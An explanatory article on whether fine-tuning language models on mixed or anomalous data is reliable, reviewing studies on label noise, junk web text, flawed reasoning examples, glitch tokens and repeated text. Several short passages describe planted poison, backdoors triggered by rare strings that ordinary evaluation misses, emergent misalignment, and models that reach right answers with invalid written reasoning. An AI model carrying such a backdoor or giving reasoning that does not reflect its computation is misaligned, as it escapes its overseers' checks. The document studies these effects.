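# Dataset anomalies and language model output: is fine-tuning on mixed or unusual data reliable?

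## How training data shape a language model, and what counts as an anomaly

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from training data, which include web pages, books, computer code and, later, example conversations. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to specialise a general model in a field, such as medicine, or to give it a particular style, such as brevity. Training data always contain some flaws, including wrong answers, garbled strings, odd vocabulary, formatting accidents and sometimes text planted deliberately. Only some of this material measurably changes what the model writes. The damaging cases have given fine-tuning on mixed data (a training set assembled from several fields, sources or formats) a reputation for being unreliable.

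### Tokens and training stages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, the larger of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

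Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Four of the K2-Horizon models were pretrained on 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model of this kind. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

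Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects most of that. The developer collects pairs of prompts and desired responses, and the model learns to predict each response token by token, as before. This trains the model to reproduce someone else's text word for word, including any mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a model of human preferences or a program that checks a mathematical result. Because the model writes the text itself, faults are more likely to come from the scorer.

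Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA, a method that takes less computation than full fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W = W₀ + BA. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged, and that the developer can merge BA into the original weights after training. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an inner width (or rank) of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

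### Why surprising text pulls harder

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a single token, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next and log is the natural logarithm. SFT sums this loss over all the tokens in a response. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when the scores change, and each training step moves the weights a little way against it. Since log p equals the correct token's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores, its slope with respect to that score is 1 − p, which *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) calls the prediction error. Every other token's score gets a downward push equal to that token's probability.

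| Probability p of the correct token | Loss, −log p | Gradient on its score, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.99999 |

The gradient on the score is therefore about ten times as large for a surprising token as for an expected one, but it has a maximum. Between the second and third rows, the loss more than doubles while the gradient barely changes, so extreme surprise acts mainly by keeping the gradient near its maximum for more steps.

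How much a few odd tokens influence a training run depends on the other tokens in the data. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that odd tokens tend to dominate when the dataset is small. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, because common phrases and syntax occur orders of magnitude more often than the rare tokens that carry the meaning. Both can be right. One hundred tokens to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 have a summed gradient of 10, while a single token at 0.01 has a gradient of 0.99.

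The effect of a surprising token also depends on what the model would have written instead. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use the term "confident conflicts" for tokens that the model rates as improbable while giving nearly all its probability to something else. They blame these tokens for forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. When they left out of the loss the tokens in the bottom 15% on both probability and uncertainty, forgetting nearly vanished on their benchmarks. But surprising tokens account for much of the learning as well as much of the damage. Discarding the least uncertain tokens outright also hurt performance on the subject being taught, with a mathematics average of 65.6, against 69.3 for a gentler method that only reduced their weight.

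A single surprising text can change a language model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate 1,320 short texts, each leading up to one of twelve keywords, and inserted them one at a time into the training of other models. After training on a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, a model offered vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. The less probable the keyword had been before training, the more it appeared in contexts where it didn't belong. The effect was slight when that probability had been above about one in a thousand. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart.

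The size of the initial gradient cannot explain that threshold, since the gradient is already 0.99 when the keyword's probability is one in a hundred. Sun and colleagues considered whether the threshold arises because an improbable token's probability has further to rise. Memorisation of the text and spread of the keyword increased together in PaLM-2, a Google model, but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they do not know the mechanism. They have better evidence that the keyword's improbability is a cause of the spread. When they rewrote the texts whose keywords spread most, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less unexpected, the spread fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the text.

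### What counts as an anomaly

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". By the paper's formal definition, a point is anomalous if its probability under the distribution of normal data is at or below a chosen threshold. Whether a point counts as an anomaly therefore depends on what is taken as normal.

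An anomaly in training data is material that departs from either the rest of the dataset or the developer's intention. Both standards are needed because each misses some anomalies. If a careless annotator mislabels 80% of the examples, the errors are typical of that dataset and are anomalous only because the developer didn't intend them. A poem that a developer deliberately includes among ten thousand contracts is intended, but it is still unlike the rest of the data.

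Anomalies in this wide sense come in six kinds.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Errors without a pattern | Typing slips, chance flips of a label |
| Systematic error | Errors that follow a rule or a habit | An annotator who marks every sarcastic review as praise |
| Rare or repeated strings | Text that is unusual in how seldom or how often it occurs | A username that appears twice, a licence notice that appears thousands of times |
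| Format accidents | Faults of packaging, with the content intact | Leftover web markup, a missing marker at the end of an answer |
| Harmless oddities | Unusual material with nothing wrong in it | Dialect, archaic spelling, an obscure hobby |
| Deliberate poison | Examples that somebody plants to teach an unwanted behaviour | Documents that tie a code phrase to gibberish |

The distinction between random and systematic errors needs the most care, because random errors partly cancel out, while systematic errors form a consistent pattern that the model can learn. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds both kinds to a dataset, each at a rate of 15%. One version flips labels at random. Another replaces the final labels with a chosen annotator's labels where the two differ, so the errors depend on the content of the example.

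Some anomalies can't be detected by looking at one item at a time. Ruff and colleagues use the term group anomaly for a set that is unusual even though each member looks normal. Repeated text fits this description, since one copy of a licence notice is unremarkable. The kinds of anomaly can also overlap, because poison is defined by its purpose and the others by their form. For example, an attacker can use a rare string as the trigger for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when that trigger is in the prompt.

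Whether a text counts as an anomaly depends on what it is compared with. A dataset of present-day medical questions and answers might include a page from an 1850 treatise that recommends lemon juice for scurvy in the spelling and phrasing of its day. The advice is correct, but the page is an anomaly relative to the rest of the dataset because its wording is improbable there. Relative to the developer's intention, it is an anomaly only if the developer wanted modern prose as well as sound medicine. The same page would not be an anomaly in the training corpus of *TimeCapsule* (2026), a language model built only from texts of 1800 to 1875, because medical texts make up 7.43% of that collection. Ruff and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly and give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in the Antarctic but not in the Amazon.

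So the page is an anomaly, but a harmless one. A filter that removed everything unusual would remove it along with the errors.

The judgment changes when the content is out of date as well as the wording. A medical treatise from 1850 also contains treatments that physicians have since abandoned. For a model meant to advise patients today, a page of those treatments is wrong, even if it accurately records the medicine of its time, and many such pages make a systematic error. Labelling the pages with their date may help less than one would hope. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that when questions named the year of a superseded guideline, models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. That result concerns recall, not fine-tuning, but it suggests that models do not reliably link medical knowledge to its date.

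### Four senses of corrupted output

People who warn that bad data "corrupt" a model can mean different things, the mildest being lower accuracy. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset of reviews cut the accuracy of Qwen2, a small open model, from 94.4% to 57.7%. Adding typing errors to 40% of the reviews left it at 94.2%.

Garbled text, such as broken words, nonsense, or an endlessly repeated phrase, does not by itself prove that the data were bad. The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks made their small models prone to repetitive loops. They added a short training stage, built from the models' own looping outputs, to suppress the loops.

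Fluent prose can still contain an unwanted habit, such as the stray vermilion, a pet phrase, or a needless disclaimer in every answer. The last category is harmful conduct, such as dangerous advice or help with a crime. The case that has drawn the most attention is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow subject behaves harmfully across many subjects.

An accuracy test catches the first of these and can miss the other three. It helps to know which sense a warning refers to, because evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the broad claim that factual, grammatical and formatting errors in data lead to false statements, weaker coherence and poorer instruction-following in outputs. It also cites a finding that step-by-step reasoning may remain robust under low or moderate noise.

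### The argument against mixed and unusual data

The case against cross-domain fine-tuning (fine-tuning on mixed data, or on one field in the hope of good behaviour in others) runs as follows.

1. Anomalies in training data can corrupt a model's output.
2. Mixed or unusual data tend to contain anomalies that inspection misses.
3. The damage spreads beyond the subject or source that it came from.
4. Clean data, meaning the examples in the same training set that do not carry the unwanted behaviour, do not cancel it.
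5. Therefore cross-domain fine-tuning is unreliable.

The first premise is easy to grant because it is only about what can happen. The second has decent support in a general form. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of automated data repair, starts from the observation that real datasets commonly contain annotation errors that nobody has identified in advance. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average of 3.4% wrong labels in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks, and correcting them changed the ranking of models. Benchmarks are among the most carefully curated datasets, so these figures show that inspection misses errors nearly everywhere, but they don't show that mixed data are worse.

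Inspection can also flag text that appears clean. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) reviewed sentences that three automatic noise detectors had all flagged, and found no reason to suspect noise in 38.7% of the English sentences and 33.1% of the French.

The argument depends mostly on premises three and four, and both are matters of degree. The conclusion would not follow if the damage spread only a little, or if clean data reduced it by nine tenths. The argument could also wrongly imply that pretraining is unreliable. Pretraining corpora are the most mixed datasets in existence, and *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) calls random noise inevitable at that scale, yet pretraining still produces useful models. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a fine-tuning set is small and comes late in training, so each odd example has a larger share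 of the influence and less text after it to counteract it. Only experiments can determine how large these effects are.

### What "reliable" should mean

Reliability and average performance are different properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) assesses reliability by consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm, four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The paper applies these dimensions to finished systems, but fine-tuning is a procedure that produces systems, and three tests are more relevant to a procedure.

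The intended gain should recur across runs. Two runs on identical data can differ because the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports training a one-billion-parameter Llama model five times on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case the researchers tried, but the size of the increase varied. Such checks are scarcer than they should be because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, repeating the training of a large model is expensive. The test requires a gain as well as consistency because a system that fails every time gets a perfect score on the consistency measure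 that Rabanser and colleagues use.

Fine-tuning should leave a model's other behaviour unchanged. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical reasoning, which raised its medical average from 72.6 to 73.6 but lowered its average on general tests from 86.1 to 81.3. Nobody had planted anything in the training data. Fine-tuning can therefore harm other behaviour without any anomaly, and a fair test of the argument has to separate this harm from the harm that anomalies cause.

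Finally, ordinary evaluation should reveal any failure. A developer who sees general scores drop by five points can change the data or abandon the run. But ordinary evaluation will almost always miss a backdoor, because the model behaves well on every prompt without the trigger, and standard test sets almost never contain the trigger.

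## Random noise, wrong answers and low-quality text

The damage from wrong training answers depends on how many there are and on whether they differ from one another or keep repeating the same wrong answer.

If 55% of the training answers to a five-option question are wrong, but the errors are spread evenly over the four wrong options, each wrong option gets 13.75% of the answers and the right one is still the most common, at 45%. If the errors all fall on the same wrong option, that option becomes the most common, at 55%.

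Training tends to reproduce each answer's share of the data. Under the cross-entropy loss, an option that makes up a share q of the answers and currently has probability p gets an average push of q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p on its score. This simplifies to q − p, which is zero when p equals q. With five options, the right answer keeps its lead until errors exceed 80% of the answers if they are spread evenly over the wrong options, but only until they exceed 50% if they all fall on the same one. At error rates between 50% and 80%, a program that always picks the most probable option would therefore, after enough training, be right every time if the errors were spread evenly and wrong every time if they agreed.

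A model can still answer wrongly when the right answer is the most likely one. If it picks its answer according to the probabilities it learned, it would get this question wrong 55% of the time, whether the errors were scattered or agreed. Developers can sharpen the probabilities by lowering a setting called temperature, T, which raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability rises from 45% to 73% if the errors were scattered, but falls to 40% if they agreed.

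Real datasets rarely repeat one question many times, but wrong answers to different questions can still follow the same pattern, such as always choosing the milder diagnosis.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random labelling errors with systematic ones. They fine-tuned Laya, a small model that reads a message, such as a support ticket, and picks one of several named answers without writing any text. Trained on clean labels, it scored 86.9% on 1,065 new items. Replacing 20% of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones lowered the score by 3.4 points. Replacing the same share with the option that clean models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Random errors caused a similar drop (8.7 points) only when they reached 40% of the labels, and they had no detectable effect at 10%.

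Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once. The wrong answers that agreed with each other were also the most plausible ones, and no run used a fixed but implausible wrong answer, so agreement may not account for the whole difference. In every noisy run, however, the model's average confidence fell below its accuracy. This fits the arithmetic well, because we would expect that gap if the right answer kept its lead with a smaller share.

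Errors in real labels often follow a pattern, particularly when a language model writes the labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) describes a model trained on such labels to mark names in text. About 79% of the names it missed, and 81% of those it marked only in part, were in places where the labelling model had also made errors. Some of that overlap may come from passages that are hard for any model, but much of it seems to come from the trained model learning the labelling model's errors.

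### Wrong answers compared with typing and grammar errors

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen conclude that wrong answers generally do more damage than grammatical errors or typing errors in the training prompts. They tested all three on five models (GPT-2, Qwen2, Qwen2.5-Instruct, Llama-2 and Gemma3) and four tasks.

An earlier version of the paper gives detailed scores for three models on three tasks. Li and Sen fine-tuned each model on 10,000 restaurant and business reviews, 10,000 questions about short passages, or 20,000 pairs of English and French sentences. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. To create wrong answers, they swapped positive and negative labels on the reviews, gave questions a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset, and paired English sentences with unrelated French ones. Typing errors affected about 10% of the words in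 a corrupted prompt, and grammatical errors about 15%.

The table lists the scores after training on clean data and after training at the 40% level. The score for the reviews is accuracy. F1 measures word overlap with the right answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Model | Clean | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
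| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

The contrast arises partly because the loss covers only the response, so the models learned to cope with typing errors in prompts but not to write them. The experiment shows that a model can learn a task well from prompts with typing errors if the answers are right, but it doesn't show how training on misspelled responses would affect the model.

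The results for reviews and translation fit the distinction between scattered and agreeing errors. A review has only two possible labels, so all the errors agree, and when 40% of labels are wrong, the right label leads by only 60 to 40. Wrong translations scatter over thousands of unrelated sentences, and when 40% of translations are wrong, Qwen2's score falls by only about two BLEU points. The question-answering results fit less well, because the wrong answers were also scattered but Qwen2 lost 18 points. Perhaps the random answers taught the model to look outside the passage, but nobody has tested that.

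Some noisy runs scored higher than the clean ones. Grammatical errors in 20% of the prompts raised Qwen2's score on questions from 68.0 to 70.7, and typing errors at the same level raised it to 70.0. Li and Sen suggest that mild noise may act as regularisation, which discourages a model from relying too closely on details of its training examples. That is plausible, but the gains are small compared with the variation they found between runs elsewhere. When they trained Llama-2 on reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, three further random seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. One of these runs beat its clean counterpart, while the 27.2% run did worse than guessing. GPT-2's jump to 44.0 with typing errors also looks like a chance result of a single run, since its score at 30% noise was 34.9.

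Li and Sen also examined which parts of the network the noise changed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the later ones usually hold more of the information needed for the task. The early layers of clean and noisy models stayed similar in most cases, but the later layers diverged. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same internal geometry, clean models trained with different seeds scored at least 0.89, against 0.11 to 0.42 for comparisons under noise. The models' ranking of the words in a prompt by weight changed little. So wrong labels seem to affect how a model turns a text into an answer more than how it reads the text. But the later layers also shifted for examples where the model's prediction stayed the same, so a shift there doesn't by itself mean a wrong answer.

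### How many wrong answers GPT-4o tolerated

Larger models writing whole paragraphs of advice may behave differently from small models choosing labels. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers about code, finance, health and law. T gives an address at the University of California, Berkeley. Ouyang and Jin work at Invisible Technologies, which supplies data for training AI and so has an interest in the conclusion that data quality matters.

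Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in code, where all were obvious. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, then rated answers to 100 questions from the same field on a five-step scale from excellent to dangerous. The next table shows the share of answers rated poor or dangerous after training with obvious errors, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

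| Correct training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| 25% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Untuned GPT-4o | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper contradicts itself about the lower error rates. In the abstract, the researchers write that 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance". In the results section, they call the effects of the same amounts insignificant. The appendix supports the results section as far as bad answers go, since training sets with 10% or 25% errors produced very few. (A column headed "Alignment %" in the same appendix shows 0 for several runs that had no bad answers at all, so the counts of grades are the safer guide.)

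The results for excellent answers support the abstract better. Untuned GPT-4o got the top grade on 89 finance questions, and the model trained on 90% correct data got it on only 16. But the researchers plot the untuned model as the point for "100% correct" data, although it had no fine-tuning. Comparisons with that point therefore mix the effect of errors in the data with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

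Fine-tuning itself, rather than the errors in the data, seems to have done most of the harm. Models trained on 90%, 75% and 50% correct data gave 16, 14 and 17 excellent finance answers. In law they gave 9, 5 and 6, against 78 before fine-tuning. Unless 10% incorrect data does as much damage as 50%, something else lowered the grades, perhaps the style or length of the training answers. A run on 6,000 correct examples would have shown which explanation was right.

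Subtle errors did less harm than obvious ones when they were equally common in the data. When only 25% of the data was correct, 6% of finance answers, 22% of health answers and 10% of law answers were poor or dangerous. The finance and health figures come from only 50 graded answers each. A subtly wrong answer may contain much correct advice, which the model can learn along with the mistake.

GPT-4o answered at temperature 0, so it always chose the most probable next token. This helps explain how training data that was half wrong could yield only about 10% bad answers, and the same models might give more bad answers under ordinary sampling. These figures also cover only answers in the subject of the training data. They don't measure what share of bad data produces emergent misalignment, because that harm appears in other subjects.

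### Random tokens in pretraining

Random text varies about as much as text can, so it should do little harm to a model's predictions. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* ran the simplest test, pretraining copies of GPT-2 on web text with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens mixed in. At 5%, the loss on clean text was 0.2% higher than without noise, and at 20% it was about 1% higher. The gap was smaller between models that had seen equal amounts of clean text, so part of the harm came from random tokens replacing clean text.

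Their explanation is that gibberish and prose share almost no contexts, so a model can learn to make only weak predictions after nonsense without changing what it predicts after an ordinary sentence. Random tokens also contain no consistent association to learn, unlike planted documents, which are designed to repeat one.

Accuracy on four text-classification tests also barely changed, from 71.2% without noise to 71.3% with 20% noise. It fell to 69.8% when the random tokens came from a narrow band of the vocabulary. This drop occurred with the simplest classifier the researchers placed on top of the model but disappeared with a slightly larger one, so it is weak evidence that concentrated noise does more harm.

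Stronger evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained each design with 20 random seeds and counted the runs that diverged, a training failure in which the loss rises and does not come back down. No run on clean data diverged. When they inserted random tokens, runs diverged more often if the noise contained fewer distinct tokens, and most often when it contained only five. Real noise can be similarly limited. Hash codes, for example, consist of digits and a few letters.

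The results were almost the same whether the five tokens were among the most common in the corpus or never appeared in it. Token rarity seems not to matter for this kind of failure, although it matters a lot when a model learns from a single surprising text.

Deeper models were more likely to diverge. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise. The random seed also had a large effect. In four example runs of a smaller model with 15% noise, identical except for the seed, two diverged. Zhang and colleagues did not use QK-layernorm, a common stabilising technique, so models that use it may diverge less often. Developers can easily notice divergence because the loss climbs during training.

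### Junk web text

Junk text from social media is low-quality, but it isn't random and most of it isn't wrong. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further pretrained four models on posts from Twitter (now X). In their main experiment, junk posts had under 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. Every model then went through the same short instruction training.

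Llama 3 8B scored 72.1% on school science questions that it had to reason through step by step after training on the comparison posts, and 57.2% after training on junk alone. On a test of finding information in long texts, the scores were 89.7 and 71.0. The science score was 71.2% with 20% junk and 69.3% with 50%, so most of the drop came when junk made up more than half of the data.

Training on the comparison posts also lowered the model's score, which was 77.2% beforehand. Subtracting that decline leaves a drop of about 15 points due to the junk.

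In 84% of its wrong answers, the junk-trained model responded without working through the question at all. The junk posts resemble errors that agree with one another, because each may be harmless but they all teach the model to be brief. Length is only part of the explanation, however. The science score fell by 10.0 points when Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, and by 16.6 points when they selected by popularity alone. They can't fully explain why popularity matters.

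The content of the posts mattered less, at least as judged by a language model. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini classified posts as either high quality or junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories. Training on the junk alone lowered the science score to 67.7%, compared with 76.6% for training on the high-quality posts. Replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality posts removed the difference.

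Later training on clean data only partly repaired the damage. Even after 50,000 instruction examples, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk data, the model remained 17.3 points below its original science score. This is worrying, but the examples came from Alpaca, where most answers are short, so they may be poorly suited to correcting a model that answers too briefly.

### Reasoning examples with wrong answers

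Fine-tuning examples can teach a model useful reasoning habits as well as brevity, even when the examples reach wrong answers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Some were correct solutions written by people. Others came from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, and the researchers sorted these by whether the final answer was right.

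On a test of competition problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on the human solutions, 19% on generated solutions with wrong answers, and 23% on generated solutions with right ones. On school arithmetic problems, it scored 29%, 40% and 38%, in the same order. These are the best scores from each training run, and each arithmetic dataset had only 594 examples, so the small differences mean little. The 11-point advantage of wrong generated solutions over correct human ones is harder to dismiss, and for Llama-3.1-8B the advantage was 20 points.

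Chandra and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the generated solutions were closer to what the small models would have written themselves. Gemma-2-2B began training with a loss of 0.58 on the wrong solutions, against 0.86 on the human ones. Having Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions, without changing the mathematics, raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20%. The second is that a wrong final answer is weak evidence about the quality of the steps before it. In a hand check, six of ten generated solutions with wrong answers had only minor faults, while four of ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

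To find out how much bad reasoning a model could tolerate, the researchers also had Gemma-2-27B write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that had right answers. As the share of flawed solutions rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the score on competition problems fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The model scored 12% before fine-tuning. The flawed solutions had starting losses as low as the others, so closeness to the model's own style clearly didn't make up for the bad reasoning.

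Training on correct answers also worked better on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on solutions with right answers and 16% after training on solutions with wrong ones. One wrong operation usually ruins a Countdown solution, so a model can learn less from a failed attempt.

The order of the steps in a training solution seems to matter more than the accuracy of any one of them. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes experiments with 4,618 long, correct solutions. The researchers either changed the content of single steps, including digits and final answers, or inserted, deleted and shuffled whole steps. Wrong content had little effect on the trained models' performance, but a broken structure reduced it sharply.

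Models can learn to give right answers even from reasoning unrelated to the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models from scratch on intermediate steps unrelated to their problems, and found performance largely comparable to that of models trained on correct steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) ran a similar test with school mathematics, training models on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in training, but never wrote a valid line of reasoning for any of them. The paper cautions that useful computation may still have happened inside the model. Grading only the final answers would miss the invalid reasoning, which matters to anyone who relies on written reasoning to check what a model is doing.

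## Rare strings, repeated text and planted documents

Random tokens mixed into a training corpus barely change what a model writes, but some data does make models write nonsense. In the best-known example, the cause is text that hardly ever appears in the training data.

### Glitch tokens

Developers set a model's vocabulary before training starts, often using different text from the training corpus. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, begins with single bytes. It repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. A username that appears often enough in the sample can become a single token. If the developer then leaves the pages with that username out of the training corpus, the vocabulary contains a token that almost never appears in training.

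A model represents each token with an input vector, a list of numbers that start at random values. A token's vector gets a gradient only when the token appears in the training text, so the vector of an absent token stays near its starting point or, if the developer uses weight decay, steadily shrinks towards zero. When a user types that token's string, the rest of the network receives a vector unlike any it received in training, and the output can be erratic.

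The model also becomes almost unable to write the token, because training only lowers the score of a token that is never correct. Tokens that cause these problems are called glitch tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins published the first report in February 2023. While sorting the token vectors of GPT models into groups, they kept finding the same odd strings near the centres of the groups, including usernames and fragments of shop software. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions, insults and the sentence "You are a banana."

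Rumbelow and Watkins then asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the ones GPT-3 failed on. This left 374 problem tokens, and they classed 133 of these as truly weird. The other 241 were often pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". Such a piece may appear often in training data but almost never on its own, so a failure to repeat a token doesn't prove that its vector is under-trained.

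Rumbelow and Watkins suggested rarity in training as a partial explanation. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, provided much better evidence. They used the models' weights to pick out the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, then tested whether each model could repeat them. The tokens a model couldn't repeat typically made up 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary. For OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, they could also count how often each token had occurred, and the signs of under-training in the weights closely tracked that count.

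Their comparison of models that share a vocabulary supports the same explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from its training data, and only 10 of the 993 tokens tested failed. OLMo v1.7 uses nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on other text, and 178 of 993 failed.

Recent models still have glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) analysed 7,895 of them from ten models. Willison (2025) described an exploration of two DeepSeek models in which the token " Nameeee" was interpreted sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

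The GPT-5 answer is wrong but close in meaning, which suggests that the token had some training. Finke's other findings support this. In gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model with the same vocabulary, about 936 tokens had very short vectors, as expected if they never appeared in training. Nearly all of them were reserved tokens or bytes that ordinary text doesn't use. But many of the strange strings, such as spam phrases from Chinese websites, had unusually long vectors, and GPT-5 could partly explain at least one of them. A token may therefore cause trouble even if it appeared a few times in training, and short vectors alone won't identify every glitch token.

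Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, showed that the fault often lies in the token rather than the text it spells. They replaced each glitch token in a prompt with smaller tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model's weights. One model took "fortawesome" for a fort-building game when it was a single token, but gave the relevant answer about an icon library when it was split into smaller ones. Across ten open models, the method repaired an average of 85% of glitch tokens.

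Tang and colleagues classify 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Their figure is far higher than Land and Bartolo's because they include any token that a model can't repeat, spell or count the characters of, and models can struggle to spell or count the characters of well-trained tokens too. The failures still matter in practice. On questions, copying and code that involved a sample of these tokens, five models averaged 45% before the repair and 68% after it. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the GPT-6 report concerns endless repetition, which can have other causes.

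Glitch tokens therefore result mostly from too little training data. Fine-tuning on text that uses the rare string in sensible contexts could supply some of the missing training, so unusual data may fix the problem in this case.

### Documents that recur in the training data

Too many copies of a text in the training data can also cause problems. Each repetition makes the model more likely to produce the exact wording, until it can reproduce parts of the text from memory.

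*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, made three passes through its supervised fine-tuning examples. The training loss dropped abruptly to 0.38 when the second pass began, and dropped again to 0.34 in the third. These losses mean that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 68%, then 71%, on a typical step. But scores on held-out tests levelled off during the first pass, so the repeats improved the model's predictions only on its training examples. The clearest drawback was the computation needed for two extra passes.

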